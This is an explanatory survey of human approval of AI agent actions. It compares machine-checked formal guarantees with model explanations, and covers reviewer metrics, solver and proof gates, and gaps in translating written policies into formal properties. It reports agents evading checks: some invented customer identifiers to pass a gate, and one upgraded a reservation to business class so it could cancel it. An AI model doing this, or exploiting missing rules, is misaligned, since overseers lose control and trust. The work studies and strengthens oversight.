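# Should people approve AI actions from formal guarantees or from the model's explanation?

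## The approval decision and how to score it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools: it runs commands, sends messages, edits files or moves money for the person who gave it a task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, use the word only for systems that plan and act on their own towards a user's goal, which excludes an assistant that only completes a line of code. Agents misread instructions, and a stranger can steer them with text planted in an email or a web page. Many products therefore make the agent pause before an action with real consequences, show what it proposes, and wait for a person's yes or no. That pause is an approval request, and the person is the reviewer. Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*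 (2026), pauses this way before irreversible steps such as a payment. The pause protects people only if a refusal stops the action, as Jarmak points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), so the system must block a rejected command as well as record the rejection.

Reviewers rarely have time to redo the agent's work, so their decision depends heavily on what the approval request shows them. It could show the result of an automated check on the action, or the model's own account of what it is doing and why.

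### Two displays and one batch of refunds

A formal property is a statement about an action in a language exact enough for a computer to decide whether it holds. An action's specification is the set of all the properties it must satisfy. A machine-checked guarantee is a program's confirmation that an action satisfies a property under stated assumptions, and the verdict is the short result shown on the reviewer's screen ("passed" or "failed"). Guarantees are attractive because they do not depend on the model's honesty or skill. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) explains that a proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. But a proof covers only the property, and whoever wrote the property may have left something out.

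An explanation is the model's account, in ordinary language, of what it proposes to do and why. It can cover anything relevant, including things nobody thought to formalise, but its form doesn't guarantee that it is true.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to refund the customers it charged twice in March. The agent searches the payment records and proposes a batch of forty refunds. The checked property is that each refund goes to the original card, no refund exceeds the charge, and the total stays under 5,000 dollars. All three conditions hold, so the verdict is "passed". In its explanation, the model writes that it confirmed a double charge for every customer in the batch, but three of the forty were charged only once.

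The property is true but incomplete. None of its three conditions concerns double charges, so a refund to someone who paid once breaks none of them. The explanation does cover whether the customer was charged twice, which decides whether the refund is right, but it is wrong. To catch the error, a reviewer who sees only the verdict must notice that a condition is missing, while one who sees only the explanation must doubt a confident sentence and check the payment records.

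Some evidence suggests that people mistake a partial guarantee for a full one. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) put a "formally verified" icon beside certain features of a prototype password manager. Three of the ten people who used it concluded that the entire product was verified, one of them because the icon appeared in several places. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but the same mistake would lead someone to approve the refund batch.

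### Four outcomes

In this section, an action is good if a reviewer who knew all the facts would allow it, and bad otherwise. A person can approve or reject either kind, so each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Good action** (all forty customers paid twice) | Correct approval: the customers get their money | False refusal: the customers wait and someone redoes the work |
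| **Bad action** (three customers paid once) | False approval: the shop pays out money it does not owe | Correct refusal: the agent has to fix the batch |

The share of requests that a reviewer approves combines correct and mistaken approvals, the two cells of the left-hand column, so it doesn't measure the quality of the reviewer's decisions. Suppose ten of 100 requests are bad. One reviewer approves the 90 good ones and refuses the ten bad ones. Another refuses ten good ones and approves everything else, including every bad one. Both have an approval rate of 90%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, which is ambiguous in the same way when taken alone. Perfect reviewers would produce that rate if 3% of the commands were bad, and so would people who clicked without reading.

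Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer. If one action in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. Scoring a reviewer takes two numbers, the share of good actions approved (H) and the share of bad actions approved (F).

### Sensitivity and leaning

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that developed around tasks like spotting a faint signal in noise, combines H and F in two ways. In this theory, every action gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of good actions form one bell curve, and impressions of bad actions form another that is lower on the scale and overlaps the first. The reviewer sets a threshold and approves every action whose impression falls above it.

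Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 97.7% becomes about 2, and 16% becomes about −1. In the model set out in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two classes apart. For example, someone who approves 97% of good actions and 97% of bad ones has a d′ of zero.

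Where the reviewer draws the line is a separate matter. A lenient reviewer with H = 97.7% and F = 50% has a d′ of 2. So does a strict one with H = 84% and F = 16%. They see equally well, and one of them lets through three times as many bad actions. The average of z(H) and z(F) measures this leaning: it is 1 for the lenient reviewer, 0 for the strict one, and negative for somebody inclined to refuse. (Psychologists usually flip the sign and call the result the criterion.)

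A new display can change people's sensitivity or their threshold for saying yes, and the two changes need different remedies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The threshold for answering "present" fell by 0.19 among people who saw only a recommendation, and by 0.34 among those who also saw explanatory information and uncertainty cues. It hardly moved for people who could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Judging word sets is very different from deciding on a refund, and answering "present" is not the same as approving an action. Still, the experiment shows that explanatory material can change how readily people say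 yes without clearly improving their ability to tell cases apart.

More detailed explanations can also make reviewers reject more correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, giving them either no account of the work behind each one or an account at one of three levels of detail. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level. But in the most susceptible model, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more elaborate. People may not shift in the same direction, especially since these models always had the evidence of each error in view, but the reason for keeping two scores still applies to them.

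*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an approval experiment on agents, and it reports both H and F. Eighty volunteers, twenty for each of four displays, judged six good and six bad proposals each. In many of the bad ones, as in the refund batch, the fault lay in earlier steps. For instance, the agent proposed sending an approved recipient a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private. The first group saw a short description of the action, and the second saw its exact details. The third also saw the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, arranged around a sentence stating the combined effect of those steps. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the pooled counts using the formulas above.

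| Display | Good actions approved (H) | Bad actions approved (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, effect stated | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Better-informed reviewers distinguished good actions from bad ones more reliably, but they also became more reluctant to approve any action. False approvals fell from 55% to 24%, and part of that drop came from this general reluctance, so the false approval rate alone would overstate how much the displays improved reviewers' judgment. The effect of the last step in the table is uncertain. After adjustment, false approvals were 7.9 points lower with the bottom display than with the one above it, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point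 increase.

Reviewers in most studies see only a handful of bad actions, so F is often exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes, adds one half to the number of bad actions approved and one to the total number of bad actions. A reviewer who approved none of four bad actions then has an F of 0.5/5, or 10%.

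### How many approved actions are bad

The shop cares less about d′ than about what gets through. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are bad, c the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches (so c is 1 − F), and a the share of good ones that the reviewer approves (the same as H). Then the share of approved actions that are bad is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)a]

The numerator is the share of requests that are bad but approved, and the denominator is the share of all requests that are approved. With p = 1%, c = 50% and a = 98%, the result is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.9702), or about 0.5%. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,752 would be approved, and 50 of those would be false approvals.

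When Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, they caught it 13.6% of the time. With c = 13.6% and p and a unchanged, the share of approvals that are false rises to about 0.9%, or 86 false approvals instead of 50. The approval rate rises only from 97.5% to 97.9%, too little to notice on a dashboard. A reviewer who caught nothing would bring the share of false approvals to about 1%. When bad actions are rare, most approvals are fine whatever the reviewer does, so careless review is easy to mistake for good review. Their rarity also makes c hard to measure without planting bad actions, as Anthropic did.

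Catching more has a price, and the same arithmetic gives it. Suppose the rates in the table above held in a workplace where 1% of requests were bad. Over 10,000 requests, moving from the short description to the fullest display would cut false approvals from 55 to 24 and raise false refusals from 825 to about 1,400. That is some 19 extra refusals of good work for each bad action stopped. It's a bargain if the bad action wipes a database and a poor deal if it misfiles a receipt. (The rates probably wouldn't hold. Half of the proposals in the experiment were bad, and Hossain and colleagues themselves expect habit to take over when violations are rare.)

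Reviewers are therefore right to lean somewhat towards approval. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calculates the best threshold for checking work by multiplying the odds that an item is sound by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. For approvals with p = 1%, those odds are 99 to 1. If a false refusal and a false approval are equally bad, the reviewer should refuse only on evidence at least 99 times more likely to come from a bad action than from a good one. If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the reviewer should refuse on any evidence that is more likely to come from a bad action than from a good one.

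### The missing experiment

A direct test would be simple to set up. Reviewers would judge the same agent actions, some good and some bad, with each reviewer randomly assigned to see either a machine-checked guarantee or the model's explanation. Researchers would then compare the two groups' sensitivity and false approvals. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and the closest studies each lack some part of the comparison. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe research on human oversight as largely conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks.

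The studies with real approval decisions do not include the two displays, a formal guarantee and the model's explanation. Hossain and colleagues deliberately kept verdicts off the screen and drew their fuller displays from a separate recorder rather than from the agent's own account. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan scored both the overreach that people blocked and the required work that they let through, which is the right way to score. But the study compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing standing rules in advance, and these differ in several respects at once.

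Studies of formal guarantees have mostly measured trust. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine handing part of a 100,000-euro inheritance to a financial adviser. Among those with an AI adviser, some read that it was backed by mathematical proof, some that an outside body had certified it, and some neither. The description made no significant difference to trust or to the sum entrusted. However, it applied to the whole system, and participants had no bad action to catch. Students in *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a tool that checks mathematical proofs, did not immediately become more confident in a doubtful proof when the screen marked it as verified. They became more confident after checking that each step matched what they meant. The refund reviewer needs to make the same check, but the students' ratings of their own confidence don't show whether they were right.

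Studies of explanations have the opposite gap because they include no formal checks. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants accepted or rejected code changes. They trusted the AI more when it explained more, but their trust was not associated with whether they followed its advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people test a new display of an agent's work. With the display, participants found errors faster, were not meaningfully more accurate, and felt surer of the agent when they missed its mistake.

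The comparison has to be pieced together from narrower questions. What can a machine establish about an action before it runs, and does the condition that matters survive when somebody translates a written policy into formal properties? *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations from English into formal rules tend to be well formed but miss the meaning. Can reviewers read a property closely enough to notice that it doesn't cover double charges? Does a model's explanation raise d′, or does it only make reviewers more likely to approve? How far does c fall by the hundredth request, and do reviewers stop checking for themselves when the screen shows "passed"? How people treat contracts, which they sign without having written the exact wording, bears on how they would treat a specification. The two displays could also be combined, with a program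 checking the model's claim about double charges against the payment records before the reviewer reads it.

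## How an action is checked against a formal property

Long before AI agents existed, programmers had to run code from sources they did not trust. In the 1990s, an application might install a small program deep inside an operating system, for instance to select the network packets it wanted. Running that program directly was fast but dangerous, because a stray memory access could corrupt the whole machine. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula proposed that the supplier send a proof of safety with the program, so that the receiver would only have to check the proof.

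The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. A simple procedure then computes a logical statement from the program and the policy. If that statement is true, the program obeys the policy. The supplier proves the statement and attaches the proof to the program. The receiver computes the statement again from the program it received, checks that the proof establishes it, and only then runs the program. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the program still obeys the policy.

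This arrangement works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The supplier may use any method to find the proof, however slow or unreliable, while the receiver relies only on the policy and a small checker. Necula estimates that a basic checker takes a couple of pages of code. In one of the paper's examples, a hand-written routine adds up the numbers in a list. The proof establishes that the routine reads only valid memory and that any result it returns is an integer, so a routine that returned the wrong sum would also pass.

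*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The agent must prove that the tool call it has chosen preserves a given constraint, and a call without a valid proof does not run. Writing an ordinary permission policy is harder because its author must establish in advance that every call it permits is harmless.

### From tool call to decision

Other systems keep the whole check on the trusted side. The agent proposes an action, such as a refund of 40 dollars on charge 8812, by naming a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. A gate between the agent and its tools intercepts the proposal. A program reads the parts of the current state that the property depends on, such as the size of the original charge or the amount already refunded today. A checker tests whether the proposal satisfies the property, given that state. The gate then runs or blocks the action and records the outcome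 for the next check.

The check must not take facts about the state from the agent, because a false claim could then satisfy the property. *NOMOS* (2026) gathers facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. *PACE* (2026) reads a numbered snapshot of the state and blocks any call that involves something it can neither snapshot nor number. For the refund batch, the gate would have to look up each original charge in the payment system.

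### Certificates for actions and sequences

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, describes a certificate for agent actions in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a small program, the kernel, checks. The certificate records the action, its arguments, the state before and the state after. It also contains proofs of three facts:

- The precondition, a requirement on the state before, held.
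- Running the action on the state before produced the state after.
- The postcondition, a requirement on how the two states relate, holds.

For one refund in the shop's batch, the two conditions could be:

Precondition: card = original card, and amount ≤ charge, and total so far + amount < 5,000

Postcondition: new total = total so far + amount, and no other account has changed

Another certificate covers a whole sequence of actions and requires each one to start from exactly the state in which the previous one ended. Suppose the agent issues its refunds one at a time, has paid out 4,980 dollars, and proposes another 30. The precondition fails when checked against the true running total. It would hold against the total from the start of the batch, but the certificate rules out that outdated figure because it doesn't match the state after the last refund.

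The kernel would still accept the three refunds to customers who paid only once. As Koomullil acknowledges, a certificate does not guarantee that the property is the right one.

The certificate includes the state after the action, so the system can complete it only once the action has run. A reviewer who decides beforehand can rely only on the precondition and, at best, a prediction of the effects. If the action sends an email, for example, the system can detect a failed postcondition only after the email has been sent.

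Koomullil tested a gate of this kind on a GPT-5 agent that worked with files in a sandbox. Because the model refused more than 95% of the planted instructions meant to provoke unsafe actions, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs. The gate blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden text patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions, though six cases are too few to rule out a false-block rate as high as 46%.

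The six unsafe actions that got through broke none of the declared conditions. Five were deletions that stayed within a limit of five. The other moved a recently changed file, and the move command had no condition on a file's age. Koomullil argues that the five deletions were not violations, which would raise the score to 12 out of 13. Either way, the gate enforced its conditions correctly, and the misses came from what those conditions left out.

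### Checking with a constraint solver

A constraint solver takes a formula with unknowns in it and looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, the formula is satisfiable. If it establishes that there are none, the formula is unsatisfiable. (On hard formulas it may give up.)

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use a solver called Z3 as the gate. The agent must state its action in typed fields, and a fixed translation, with no language model involved, turns the fields into a formula. The solver then receives

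current state ∧ action ∧ safety rules

where ∧ means "and". If the combination is satisfiable, the action runs. If it is unsatisfiable, the gate blocks it. The agent does not supply a proof, because Wu and colleagues worry that a model could write one that doesn't match what it then executes. Necula's receiver avoids that mismatch in another way, by computing the statement from the program itself.

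In one worked example, an agent may transfer up to 500 a day. One rule keeps the total sent within the limit, and another allows a limit other than 500 only at privilege level 10 or above. The agent starts at level 1. If it has sent 450 and proposes another 100, the new total would be 550. The rules require a total of at most 500, so no values satisfy both the rules and the proposed transfer, and the gate blocks it. Splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around the limit, because the state holds the running total.

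The state can record other kinds of history. In a second scenario, an agent read a confidential database, which permanently marked its session, and then tried to switch to the public internet. A rule barred marked sessions from that network, so the solver found a contradiction. Many of the bad actions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were of this kind.

In the transfer scenario, the solver-based gate judged every sequence correctly for all five models that produced valid runs. Rules that looked at one action at a time were right only half the time for four of the five. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average and the judge about 15 seconds, although the solver's figure covers only the solving. The attacks were attempts to break the same two rules that the solver enforced, which makes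 its perfect score less impressive. Wu and colleagues present the scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical measure of security.

### A possible safe outcome and a guaranteed one

A satisfiable result is weaker than it sounds. It means that at least one set of values makes the action and the safety rules true together, so a safe outcome is possible. A guarantee requires a different test, on the formula

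current state ∧ action ∧ not (safety rules)

If this formula is unsatisfiable, the action and a violation cannot occur together. We call the earlier formula the consistency test and this one the violation test.

Suppose the shop's refunds total 4,600 euros. The bank will convert them later at a rate between 1.05 and 1.12 dollars per euro, and the total must stay under 5,000 dollars. At 1.05 the batch costs 4,830 dollars, so the consistency test returns satisfiable, and a gate that relied on it would approve the payment. But at 1.10 the batch costs 5,060 dollars. The violation test would find a case like this, called a counterexample.

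Running both tests separates four situations.

| Safe outcome possible? | Violation possible? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The action is safe in every case the description allows |
| Yes | Yes | Safety depends on something still open |
| No | Yes | Every outcome breaks a rule |
| No | No | The description of the state and action contradicts itself |

The bottom row shows why the violation test is not enough on its own. If a translation error gave one refund two different amounts, no outcome would fit the description, so the test would find no violation and the gate would pass the batch.

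The two tests agree when the state and the action fix every value that the rules mention, without contradiction. Only one outcome is then possible, so if a safe outcome exists, it will happen. The transfer example meets this condition because the amount sent so far, the new amount, the limit and the privilege level are all known numbers, and the new total follows by addition. In their general safety proof, Wu and colleagues also assume that the real action does exactly what its description states, with no side effects.

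A programmer can easily break this agreement by accident. The example's published update rules define the new total and the new limit but not the new privilege level, and the proof uses the level from before the action. If a programmer tested the rule against the new level and forgot to state that the level stays the same, the solver could set the new level to 10. An illegal change to the limit would then pass the consistency test.

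*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) uses the violation test for agents that sign cryptocurrency transactions, where prices can move between the check and the trade. The solver lets each price take any value within a range and searches for a breach of the policy. If it finds none, the policy holds throughout the range. Otherwise, the gate refuses to sign and returns the breach as the reason, for example a loss of 3,458 dollars at two particular prices. According to the paper, this policy doesn't need a solver, because the worst case always occurs with each price at one end of its range, and a short program could try those combinations. With a solver, though, engineers don't have to work out where the worst case lies again whenever the policy changes.

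*Soteria* (2026) applies the same logic to a whole plan before any of it runs. At each tool call, the facts known at that point must imply the tool's precondition, meaning that no case can satisfy those facts and violate the precondition. Every possible path through the plan must also comply with the policy, and the plan must never get stuck halfway.

### What "verified" can mean

A vendor could apply the word "verified" to four quite different kinds of check.

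One method is to prove that a policy keeps a system out of forbidden states. *Tether* (2026) uses Lean to prove that no sequence of actions permitted by a given policy, however long, can take the system from its starting state to a forbidden one. The proof is by induction. It shows that the starting state has a property that no forbidden state has, and that every action the policy permits preserves that property. A language model tries to write the proof, and its mistakes don't make the result less reliable because Lean rejects faulty proofs. The proof is about the policy, so a gate still has to enforce that policy on each action.

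Model checking explores the states that a model of the system can reach. The search may stop at a fixed depth. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), a clean result covers only sessions up to a chosen length, so the guarantee does not cover a violation that takes one more step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a realistic software task may involve hundreds. Similar checks can also examine the approval process itself. The survey describes AgentProof, a tool that analyses the graph of steps an agent may follow. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a policy about human gates, the points where a person has to step in.

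A run-time check tests one action against the current state just before the action runs. Wu and colleagues' solver and Koomullil's preconditions both work this way. *NOMOS* reaches a decision in microseconds. AgentSpec, another system in the survey, takes milliseconds per rule and prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. But a run-time check cannot assess steps that the agent has not yet proposed.

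Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the task gets done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports an experiment on customer-service tasks in which a gate stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal they tried other routes, and some invented customer identifiers to get past a check. The experiment used two small open-weight models, and stronger agents may do better. Another design, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted alternative instead of only refusing. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

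A learned classifier estimates from examples whether an action looks unsafe, and a language model acting as judge does much the same. Their reliability is measured by how often they were right on past cases. Meta's LlamaFirewall, which relies largely on such components, cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. That is a good result, but it doesn't guarantee protection against new kinds of attack. Judges are also slow. When *NOMOS* reimplemented a system that had a language model read the whole dialogue before each change, simulations took 74% longer. However, a classifier can assess things that are hard to define formally, such as whether an email to a customer is insulting.

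### What the guarantee rests on

Even a correct proof depends on parts that the proof does not cover. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system with a core verified in Lean, gives an unusually full list of them. It includes the translation of the policy, the transport of messages, Lean's own compiler and the application's descriptions of its tools. For the refund batch, the main parts could fail like this:

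| Trusted part | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Checker | A bug makes it accept a formula it should reject |
| Translation | The agent proposes euros and the formula treats them as dollars |
| State data | The payment records omit a refund made an hour ago |
| Tool description | The refund tool also issues a voucher, which its description omits |
| Gate | The agent can reach the payment system by a route that avoids the check |
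| Property | No condition requires a double charge |

The checker is usually the least worrying part, since it is small or widely used and doesn't change from one task to the next. The state data and the property are harder to get right. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) guarantees that its checker will make no errors in either direction, provided that the data about the world is complete and the rules encode the policy correctly, including edge cases. Meeting those conditions is much of the difficulty. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could exploit a missing rule while complying with all the others. The next section covers how rules go missing.

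Human approval adds a weakness because it takes time. *Agenra*'s formal results assume that the system handles one call at a time, so that nothing changes between the check and the action. A reviewer may take ten minutes to answer, and in that time another employee might refund one of the same customers. The gate should therefore repeat the check after the reviewer approves. Snapshot numbers like those in *PACE* would show whether the state had changed. Repeating the check adds little delay, since Koomullil puts the time to recheck a certificate at under 100 milliseconds.

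### What a reviewer could see

If the gate blocks every action that fails the check, every request that reaches the reviewer is marked "passed", so the mark can't help the reviewer tell good actions from bad ones. The gate still reduces the share of bad actions the reviewer sees. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are bad and the gate stops two-thirds of them without stopping any good ones, as in Koomullil's small test. Then only about a third of 1% of the requests that reach the reviewer are bad. Those bad requests all satisfy the property, so the reviewer's job is to judge what the property leaves out.

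The approval screen has to show the property itself so that the reviewer has a chance to notice a missing condition. For example, it could say "Checked: original card, amount within charge, total under 5,000 dollars." Beside the property, it should list the assumptions behind the check, such as the time at which the gate read the payment records.

Koomullil proposes a fuller record, an "assurance card" of about thirty fields. Its overall verdict can be "certified", "partial" with a list of the unchecked layers, "residue" when only part of an output passes, or "abstain". The rule for labeling a card "certified" does not cover the card's expiry time, which is left to a separate policy, so a reviewer who saw only the label could rely on an outdated check. Koomullil has specified the card but not yet tested it in use.

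When an action fails, the system can show why. In Koomullil's test, all 13 blocks (the 12 unsafe actions and one harmless request for information about a file outside the permitted area) left a log entry with the failed condition, the offending value and the expected value. These entries help whoever maintains the rules. A counterexample is most useful to a reviewer when the action could turn out to be either safe or a violation, because a person then has to decide. In the euro example, the screen could show that the batch would cost 5,060 dollars at a rate of 1.10. The reviewer could then accept the risk, wait for the rate to settle or ask for a smaller batch.

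## How written policies become checkable properties, and what is lost

A proof that an action meets a property cannot show that the property is what people want, because what they want exists only in their heads or in a policy written in ordinary language. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SWE-Proof*, a benchmark of formally verified software repairs, that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an informal intention. People have to judge the match themselves.

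### An airline rule becomes a formula

*Soteria* checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. It includes a translated policy for an airline's customer-service agent. One rule forbids the agent from canceling a reservation once the passenger has flown part of it.

The translation starts with the tools. Each tool has a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. A contract covers a single call, so rules about the order of calls become formulas over the trace, the record of every tool call so far with its inputs and result. The rule about flown flights becomes:

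∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires that before every call c that cancels a reservation, there is a call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. Because the formula refers to the lookup's result rather than to the flights themselves, it agrees with the English rule only if the lookup is right and the passenger doesn't board between the lookup and the cancellation.

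A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy document and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and write formulas for the cases the model missed. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for file and office work.

Across 207 tasks and four models, no run broke a formula, while the best alternative complied on 93% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the shop tasks, compared with 46.5%. Success rates were much lower on file and office work, between 9.3% and 18.6%.

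The perfect compliance score measures compliance with the formulas, so it can't show what the translation lost. The second airline formula allows a cancellation if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the passenger has insurance. An example plan in the same paper accepts insurance only if the reason for cancelling is health or weather. The formula omits the reason, so it would also allow an insured passenger to cancel because their plans changed. One likely cause is that passengers give their reasons in conversation, while the trace holds only tool calls. Recording the reason as an input to the cancellation tool would not fully solve this, because the agent would fill it in.

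The translation also loses part of the compensation rule, which grants 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. One formula requires the amount to be either 100 or 50 dollars per passenger, and another requires the flight to be either cancelled or delayed, but neither ties the amount to the event. An agent could pay three delayed passengers 300 dollars instead of 150 and satisfy both formulas. Human reviewers had checked these formulas, and *Soteria* reports correcting others during an audit of its results.

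A written policy sometimes has more than one reasonable reading. *PolicyBank* (2026), which studies gaps between written policies and intended behaviour, proposes a clarification that lets an insured customer cancel after giving any reason. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline policy that *Soteria* translates and found 15 points where a competent agent could defend more than one action. For example, passengers with the cheapest tickets can't change flights but can upgrade their cabin, and the policy doesn't specify whether they may upgrade first and then change flights. A later version of the benchmark allows this in one task and forbids it in another. Translating such a policy into a formula requires choosing one reading, and a reviewer who sees only "passed" won't know that anyone made that choice.

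### Obligations in a car and records in place of a history

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) leaves the translation of written policies entirely to a model. The system it describes checks a voice assistant in a car. One rule requires the assistant to close every window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The model turns this rule into a short procedure that reads the window positions, finds those above 20%, and requires a call to close each of those windows. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the procedure requires two calls.

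If the model cannot produce a valid call for a rule, that rule becomes only advisory. On 30 hidden tasks with three attempts each, the assistant succeeded at least once on 80.0% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline, and all three times on 53.3%, compared with 50.0%. Bouchekir and colleagues note that the checks produce no output when no translated rule covers a task. On an approval screen, this could easily look like a pass.

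*Soteria* keeps every tool call, so a new formula can refer to anything in the trace. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead checks a fixed set of fields that summarise the situation. A program fills some fields directly, such as whether the user still has to approve something. A language model fills others by choosing from a short list, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email. Before deployment, a solver confirms that no combination of field values lets the rules permit what a safety requirement forbids.

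That proof covers every possible record, but not whether a record matches the real situation. If the model labels an attacker's account number as the user's own, the rules are applied correctly to a false description. Such errors seem to have done little damage in testing. With the defence, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs on one benchmark and in none on another. Without it, they succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of runs on the first benchmark. But one of the four models completed fewer ordinary tasks on that benchmark with the defence, 60.0% compared with 76.7%.

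### How a property fails while its proof stands

The compensation formulas are too weak because they allow some wrong payments as well as the right ones. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. Ma and colleagues found that when an agent wrote its own specifications, the usual failure was that they were partial in this way.

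A property can also hold trivially, because a condition of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the shop adds the condition "if the refund's reason is 'duplicate', the customer paid twice", but the payment system records the reason as "double charge". The condition never applies, so every batch passes it. Experts make such mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an AI audit of 161 specifications that a benchmark used as its correct answers. The audit flagged 80 of them at least once as having bugs, and the error types it lists include missing brackets that leave a condition with no effect.

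In other cases the property is correct but is checked against inaccurate information about the world. The car system starts from the last reading of the windows and simulates the assistant's actions since then. It marks a value as unknown when it can't predict an action's effect. But if a passenger opened a closed window by hand after the last reading, the system would still treat it as closed.

Finally, the harm may come from something the property doesn't cover. In a test without any checks, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. *Soteria* describes this as a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of the 24 published formulas forbids it. An agent could use the same workaround and satisfy every formula if it also checked for flown flights and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

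The refund batch fails in the same way, and the missing clause about double charges could read:

For every charge c in the batch, c is from March and there is another charge c′ such that
order(c′) = order(c) ∧ amount(c′) = amount(c) ∧ c′ is not in the batch ∧ nobody has refunded c′

The batch now fails because the three customers who paid once have no second charge, and the gate can list them. This short clause is easy to get wrong. If it left out the order number, a customer who bought two identical gifts in separate orders would count as charged twice. Each charge in a pair duplicates the other, so without the last two conditions the agent could refund both and the customer would get the goods for free.

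### How often machine-written properties match the intention

In measurements from 2026, models wrote correct specifications between about a quarter and nine-tenths of the time. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They ran each specification on the official test cases and on inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and other frontier models managed 51.1% to 57.8%. Models failed to specify some problems that they could solve correctly in code.

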